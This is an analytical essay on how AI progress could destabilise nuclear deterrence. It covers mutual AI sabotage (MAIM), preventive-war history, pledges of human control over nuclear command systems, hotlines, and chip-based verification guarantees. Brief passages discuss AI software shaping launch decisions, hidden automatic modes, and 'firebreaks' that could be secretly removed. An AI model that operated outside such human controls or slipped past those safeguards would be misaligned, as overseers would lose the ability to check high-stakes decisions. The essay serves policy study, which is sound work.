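Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, both technology executives, think threats of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect rivals to disable any project that seems likely to give one state control over the others. If every government knows this, none should try for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state could escalate in four steps:

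1. spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs;
2. openly attacking data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons;
3. bombing the data centres;
4. widening the conflict to targets unrelated to AI.

They consider sabotage relatively easy, and want data centres placed far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an unbeatable advantage. Patell and Guest quote them as saying that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

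IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will therefore attack American AI projects, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The third claim may be the weakest, because a country under attack might instead hide its project and speed it up.

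Critics also object that nobody can say what would trigger an attack. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that under mutual assured destruction the red line is obvious, since everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. AI progress comes in many small steps, and a government could always argue for waiting until the next one. A threat with no clear trigger is hard to believe, and the other side can cross the line without realising it.

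The threat may also be hard to carry out. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify a war. He thinks the Cold War analogy is backwards, because the threat of mutual destruction kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

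Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. If AI projects became very hard to hack, governments would have only missiles left to enforce the threat. A government might then bomb a data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival was training its most powerful model there. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with less computing power, so destroying the largest data centres would only slow them down.

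These objections count more against the idea that MAIM would reliably stop anyone than against the prediction that governments will attempt sabotage, which is cheap and easy to deny. An attack on a data centre would leave the victim's nuclear forces intact. It could still lead to nuclear war if warning satellites detected incoming missiles and nobody could tell what they carried, or if the attacker expected retaliation and struck the victim's nuclear forces first.

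### What governments have done before

Governments have often considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, and sometimes carried them out.

| Possible attacker and target | Target's nuclear weapons at the time | Did it attack? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, 1949–54 | 1 at first, about 150 by the end | No |
| United States, China, 1963–64 | None | No |
| Soviet Union, China, 1969 | A few dozen | No |
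| Israel, Iraq, 1981 | None | Yes |
| Israel, Syria, 2007 | None | Yes |
| Israel and United States, Iran, 2025 | None | Yes |
| Ukraine, Russia, 2025 | More than 4,000 | Yes, but only bombers and other aircraft |

The closest parallel to a leading power watching its advantage disappear is the American debate of the early 1950s. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. President Truman rejected the idea of starting a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to begin a war at the moment of its choosing, but by the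 end of 1954 official policy ruled out preventive war. American leaders objected on moral grounds and also expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning much of Western Europe.

In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about stopping China's nuclear programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

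After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow bombed China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert that October. No attack came, and historians still disagree about whether Moscow was bluffing. Of all the cases, this comes closest to a great power contemplating an attack on a much smaller nuclear arsenal. It shows how a threat against a country's nuclear programme could lead it to put its forces on alert.

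Israel attacked Iraq and Syria when neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Syria did nothing in response. Iraq then built a larger, secret programme, which the 1991 Gulf War interrupted. Iran answered the attacks of June 2025 with missiles, and by the following spring the United States was at war with it again. Iran had also suffered covert sabotage around 2010, when Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of its uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and no war followed.

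Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, finds that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it would take a rival across an important military threshold, above all acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel had such a threshold to act on, but a government watching a rival's AI would have no sign as clear as a first nuclear test or a reactor about to start up.

War also seems more likely when a declining state expects to win quickly. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines 12 shifts of power among great powers between 1860 and 1945. War was likely when the declining state had a strategy of rapid manoeuvre, and unlikely when it expected a long war of attrition. Most of that period came before nuclear weapons, which now make even a quick victory doubtful. If the pattern holds, a declining state is more likely to try sabotage, which seems quick and cheap,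 than to start a war.

### The attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which its agents had hidden in lorries and driven close to the airfields. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones used AI to stay on course after losing contact with their operators.

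Several of the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons, so the attack damaged part of an existing arsenal. Russia's deterrence policy, revised the year before, arguably allowed a nuclear response, but Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

Russia's response to Ukraine's attack on its bombers does not show that a nuclear power will tolerate attacks on its nuclear forces. Russia had been using the bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious reason to attack them. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to use in a follow-up attack, and Russia still had about 1,600 warheads deployed on its land-based and submarine missiles. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether it would attack their missile silos next.

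Drones smuggled close to their targets could damage a data centre's power supply as easily as they could damage a parked bomber. Fearon mentions the drone attack on bombers while arguing that a state facing a perfect missile defence could instead smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory. Cheap, hidden weapons would therefore help a state that is behind in the AI race attack the leader's AI projects, but they would also give it another way to retaliate, so it would have less need to attack.

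### Who is ahead?

A government can count a rival's data centres from satellite images and estimate their electricity use. This shows how much computing power the rival has, but not how well the rival uses it. The strongest models may also be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses described earlier while testing unreleased models, so outsiders who judged the companies by their public products would have underestimated what the companies could do.

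Even a government that had stolen the models might not know what they meant for its security. A high score in mathematics or programming does little to show whether a model can help find a submarine. That depends on sensors, weapons and secret military work, which public tests don't measure. Mazarr also expects progress to be uneven, so a country could be far ahead in one field and behind in another.

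It is also hard to know whether a lead belongs to a company or to its government. Private companies develop the leading American models, and Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt the US government's ability to control and use them. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

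In a RAND exercise called *Infinite Potential*, participants acting as American officials learned that China had reportedly launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government help. They concluded that the government needed to understand AI development at home and abroad much better.

Uncertainty can discourage an attack or encourage one. In the earlier example, a laggard that doubted each of the three beliefs had good reason not to attack. But the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, because states could misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, replies that speed is dangerous because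 competitors cut corners on safety and security. He warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

Kreps's argument works only if the facts are reassuring. Clear evidence that a rival's AI couldn't find submarines would reassure governments, but clear evidence that it could find them would remove the doubt that had been holding an attacker back. Uncertainty probably restrains governments in peacetime, when few leaders would start a war over an unconfirmed report. In a crisis, it may instead push them toward attacking, because a leader who doesn't know what a rival's AI can do can't rule out that it could find their submarines.

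### Beijing and Moscow

Chinese officials don't seem to expect a sudden defeat in the AI race. Mazarr says that most reports on their thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. Chinese officials also see long-term advantages in open models that other countries adopt. On this view, China faces no deadline after which it would be too late to attack. But Chinese military researchers do worry that American AI could help find their missiles. Beijing could therefore be anxious about its nuclear forces even if it is calm about AGI. Its response so far has been to build more silos and warheads.

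Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first. Russia has since fallen far behind, which in theory gives it the strongest motive for preventive action. According to an analysis published by Russia Matters, a Harvard project, Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2014 was probably preventive, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. When American missile defences threatened its ability to retaliate, Russia developed weapons that could get around them, such as the Poseidon torpedo. Its record suggests that it would respond to an American lead in AI in much the same way.

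### Is the race worth the risk?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They count preventive war and nuclear instability among the costs. A race leaves less time to calm a crisis or negotiate, and it increases hostility just as AI may be making nuclear forces easier to find and speeding up military decisions.

The paper presents the choice between holding back and racing as a game. The table gives a country's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then with the paper's corrections.

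| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as corrected | 3 | 1 |

Supporters of racing assign values to the outcomes so that a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Critics assign a lower value to winning, because AGI may not bring dominance, and to a race between both countries, because of the risk of catastrophe. They stress that only the order of the values matters.

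Even with these corrections, racing does better than holding back if the rival races, and equally well if the rival holds back. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of racing regardless of what the country does, racing is worth 2 and holding back 1.5. The argument therefore depends on their further claim that racing provokes the rival to race. Suppose the rival has an 80 percent chance of racing if the country races and a 20 percent chance if it holds back. Racing is then worth 1.4 and holding back 2.4.

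Some researchers doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the many models that developers release openly. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public statements or known spending that it was racing to build AGI. He could have missed a secret programme. But if he was right, Americans who race because they believe China is racing could prompt China to start.

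## What would reduce the incentive to strike first?

In Ellsberg's formula, striking first makes sense when the chance of being attacked (p) exceeds the loss from striking first (F) divided by the loss from being struck first (S). Proposals to prevent a first strike therefore try to make an attack seem less likely or a first strike less rewarding. A government can adopt some of these proposals alone, but others would require the country leading in AI to give up part of its lead.

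### What a government can do alone

A government can raise its rival's F by ensuring that more of its own weapons would survive a first strike. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding each missile submarine at sea. If two are out, it has a 64 percent chance of finding both, but if four are out, its chance of finding them all falls to 41 percent. The extra patrols cost money, and China would also have to keep more warheads on its missiles in peacetime. A rival can check the change by photographing empty berths from space. It will probably be less alarmed by four submarines always at sea than by two extra ones leaving port during a crisis.

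Protecting an arsenal is more reassuring to rivals when the protection doesn't also make a first strike easier. Decoys add little to a country's ability to attack. A new ICBM with several warheads might survive to retaliate, but it could also destroy several silos in a first strike.

Relying less on launch on warning would reduce the danger that a false alarm starts a war. Lieber and Press (2023) explain in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that the United States can launch on warning but plans its forces so that enough would survive an attack even without high alert or a quick decision. This requires spare weapons and duplicate command links. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wants the major nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Russia would find this hardest because it depends heavily on land-based missiles.

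A rival can't verify a promise to wait before launching, and a president could break that promise within minutes. The rival could more easily verify that a country had taken the warheads off its missiles, but putting them back in a crisis could look threatening.

Governments could also look for dangerous uses of AI in their own nuclear systems. A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic search for ways someone could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States did one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI. It warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, or that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers might ask, for example, whether a chatbot's summary could reach a warning officer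 with no sign of where it came from, much as the false report about the Chinese ship reached American commanders.

These reviews cost little compared with new submarines, but few people can do them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review would reassure rivals only slightly, because no government would show them its own weaknesses. It would mainly reduce false alarms and bad reports at home.

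### Promises to keep people in control

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, ahead of a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes France and Britain's wording of the pledge, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2024 wording is narrower because it leaves out warning and intelligence analysis, which inform the decision but are not part of it.

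American law does little to guarantee human control over nuclear launches. In December 2024 Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control.

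The 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of the launch decision does not address most of the problem. In Ellsberg's terms, warning software could estimate p, and targeting software could estimate how many enemy weapons would survive, which largely determines F. A president who compared the two and ordered a strike would have kept the pledge, even if both estimates were wrong. The pledge also allows uses of AI that are already under way. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, helping it interpret vast streams of data.

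The pledge is also hard to check. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see the software in a command post, and a system that normally waits for a person's approval might have a hidden automatic mode. Kimball suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. A government could build these without an agreement, but its rivals would still have to trust that it hadn't removed them.

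Still, the pledge is worth having because a government would give up only the chance to make its threats more believable by having a computer carry them out. The pledge discourages governments from building a fully automatic version of the Soviet system Perimeter, which a faulty sensor might set off.

The nuclear powers have resisted going further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which would include warning systems. The resolution isn't binding, yet no nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from a research school in Singapore, sets out their reasons:

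- The United States, Britain and France voted against it because the text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3. China gave similar reasons but abstained.
- Russia voted against it, saying that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.
- Pakistan abstained, partly because the text ignored risks from AI outside NC3.

The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the text could lead to centralised global control of the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

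Diplomacy in 2026 produced no agreed rules either. The NPT review conference ended in May without a consensus document, even though, as Perry World House notes, its chair had tried to reduce the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. On 4 December, the parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear arsenals. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

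The five main nuclear powers have been more willing to fund research. All five helped pay for a new centre on AI and security at the UN's disarmament research institute, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said AI was spreading into so many areas, including early warning, that it was hard to say "at which point we're actually really losing control".

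### Talks and hotlines

The United States and China have made more progress on communication than on rules. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use different names for the technology. The White House calls it "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

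Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 pledge, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised three-way talks on reducing nuclear risks, though *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no new arms control agreement.

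A hotline can lower a government's estimate of the chance of an attack during a crisis, but only if the other side uses it to provide evidence that an attacker would be unlikely to provide. A denial over the phone is weak evidence because a government planning an attack would also deny it. Advance notice of a missile test is better evidence. Suppose one rocket sets off an alarm that is equally likely to mean an attack or a test. If 90 percent of tests match a notice filed days earlier, and only 10 percent of attackers would have filed a false one, a matching notice cuts the chance of an attack from 50 to 10 percent. The notice also has to reach the radar crew, which did not happen in Russia in 1995.

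Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. A similar agreement for AI could require a government to report false alarms raised by its software and any intruders it found in its command network. Such reports would mean admitting a weakness to a rival. Secrecy and political quarrels can block even modest plans of this kind. In 1998 the American and Russian presidents agreed to share missile warning data, and their governments later planned a joint centre in Moscow, which never opened.

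Perry World House considers the worry that diplomats can't keep up with AI overstated, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. It adds that companies already publish some of their standards and testing methods, so an agreement could refer to these without exposing secret programmes. This reasoning is convincing for rules about how officers use AI, but less so for limits on what AI can find, since better image analysis could make existing satellites more dangerous without much retraining.

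### Limits on what a rival can find or destroy

Limits on weapons and sensors would go further, because they could raise F directly.

| Proposed limit | What a rival would worry less about losing | What the rival could check | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on NC3 | Its ability to order retaliation | Satellites approaching its own, but not hidden malware | Some of the same satellites and links serve conventional forces |
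| No tracking of missile submarines in agreed waters | Its submarines | Only intruders that it detects | Its navy wants to hunt other vessels there |
| A cap on interceptors | The missiles that survive a first strike | Numbers in silos and in orbit | It wants protection from smaller nuclear powers |
| A cap on radar satellites | Its mobile launchers | Numbers, but not how software uses the images | Its conventional forces depend on them |

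India and Pakistan have set a limited precedent for protecting NC3. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. The agreement names reactors and fuel plants but not command posts. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, which suggests that a wider agreement would be useful but might not survive a war. A ban on cyberattacks would be the hardest part of such an agreement to enforce, because a government that found malware in its network might not know who had put it there, or whether the intruder wanted to spy or to block a launch order.

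A sanctuary for missile submarines could help their hunters by narrowing the area they have to search. In the earlier example, two attack submarines needed about nine weeks to sweep 600,000 square kilometres. They could sweep a sanctuary of 200,000 square kilometres in about three weeks. To prove that an intruder had been there, the missile submarines' owner would also have to reveal something about its own sensors. The Soviet Union proposed such zones during the Cold War, and the United States refused.

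Interceptors are easier to limit. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors each at a single site. The United States withdrew in 2002. If a defence fires four interceptors at each warhead, 100 could engage 25 warheads. That might be enough against North Korea, but it would not stop the roughly 100 warheads on one surviving Russian submarine. A cap could therefore leave the United States some protection without threatening Russia's ability to retaliate. The United States instead plans to expand its missile defences with Golden Dome.

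A cap on sensors looks like the least likely measure. Armies also use radar satellites to find tanks, and companies sell radar images for many other purposes. A state could stay within an agreed number of sensors and still find more launchers by improving its software, and rivals could not count those improvements.

### Guarantees built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores whether AI chips could help. Each chip would carry an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could show other governments how the chip had been used, for instance that no training run had exceeded an agreed size, and could block computations that broke agreed rules.

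Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that such chips might support. In a "sovereignty guarantee", a state would promise not to use AI to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, but could otherwise develop AI as it liked. A "balance of power guarantee" would keep any state from getting too far ahead, for example by limiting the size of models or the computing power used to train them.

Only the sovereignty guarantee targets first strikes directly, but it is much harder to verify. A chip can measure how much computation it has done, but usually not what people will do with the result. For example, software that helps a biologist track whales might also help a navy track submarines. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. They suggest this might become closer to possible if AI running on such chips did most of the research, though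 it would still be very intrusive.

Governments would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one chip in 1,000, chosen at random. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 chips, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but only about a 10 percent chance if it had altered 100. Someone trying to steal a powerful model might need to compromise only one chip, so inspectors would need other safeguards, such as cameras and staff in the factories. They would also have to keep track of powerful chips made without the extra processor.

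The leader in AI would prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee rather than a balance of power guarantee, which would take away much of its advantage. But if a rival accepted a sovereignty guarantee, the leader might years later invent an unforeseen way to destroy the rival's weapons, and by then the rival would be too weak to demand better terms. The rival therefore has reason to insist early on the stricter limits of a balance of power guarantee, while it still has some leverage.

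The chips could help with the commitment problem described earlier, in which a state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. If all or most members had to approve any change to the rules, a new president couldn't cancel them overnight. A state could still leave by making ordinary chips, but others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the system would also create a new danger, because a state that secretly found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rivals remained bound by them.

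### Would American superiority be safer?

Lieber and Press think the United States would gain little by holding back. Their 2017 argument, summarised in International Security, goes roughly as follows:

1. The United States needs better sensors and more accurate missiles for conventional war, so it will keep improving them.
2. These also threaten nuclear arsenals, so rivals will feel less safe and build more weapons whatever Washington says about its intentions.
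3. Restraint would therefore do little to prevent an arms race. It could leave the United States less able to deter a war, to stop an enemy from escalating, or to protect itself if deterrence failed.

Lieber and Press also warn against further cuts in nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has 400 silos and its rival has 300 conventional missiles, each able to destroy one silo. At least 100 silos would survive an attack. If a treaty cut the silos to 200 but left the conventional missiles alone, the rival could destroy them all. Lieber and Press add that countries with the best technology may favour nuclear cuts for this reason, while countries that are behind will resist them.

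Critics of counterforce reply that it leads rivals to expand their arsenals and raise their alert levels. Suppose that, in Ellsberg's terms, new weapons cut the American threshold for striking first from 0.8 to 0.2. If China then builds more missiles and prepares to launch on warning, the threshold may return to 0.8. The United States would then have spent money without gaining an advantage, and a Chinese false alarm would be more dangerous. China's build-up, as Zhang explains it, and Russia's Poseidon torpedo fit this account fairly well.

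In 2017, Lieber and Press acknowledged that better counterforce could set off arms races and lead rivals to deploy their weapons in dangerous ways. In 2023 they warned that current American policy could require another one to two thousand deployed warheads, which Russia and China would feel pressure to match. The United States plans to retaliate only against military targets, many of them hardened, so hundreds of its weapons have to survive an attack. Lieber and Press suggest that it should instead deter an all-out Russian or Chinese attack on American cities by threatening Russian and Chinese cities. If 100 surviving warheads were enough for that, a total force of 1,000 might suffice. They would reserve the threat of disarming strikes for regional enemies such as North Korea.

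Their proposal would break with the American policy of not deliberately targeting civilians. They answer that current plans would kill millions of civilians anyway, because many military targets are in cities and explosions at ground level spread fallout. The change would reduce the pressure to build more warheads, but it might not reassure Russia or China, because neither could check where American missiles were aimed and crews can change a missile's target quickly.

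It is also difficult to build forces that threaten regional enemies but not great powers. The satellites that search for North Korean launchers can also pass over China, and interceptors meant for North Korean missiles might stop the few Chinese ones that survived a first strike. Lieber and Press are probably right that the United States won't give up better sensors. That argument applies less to building thousands of interceptors in orbit or following every Chinese missile submarine from port, because the United States could forgo both and still keep the sensors and precision weapons it needs for conventional war.
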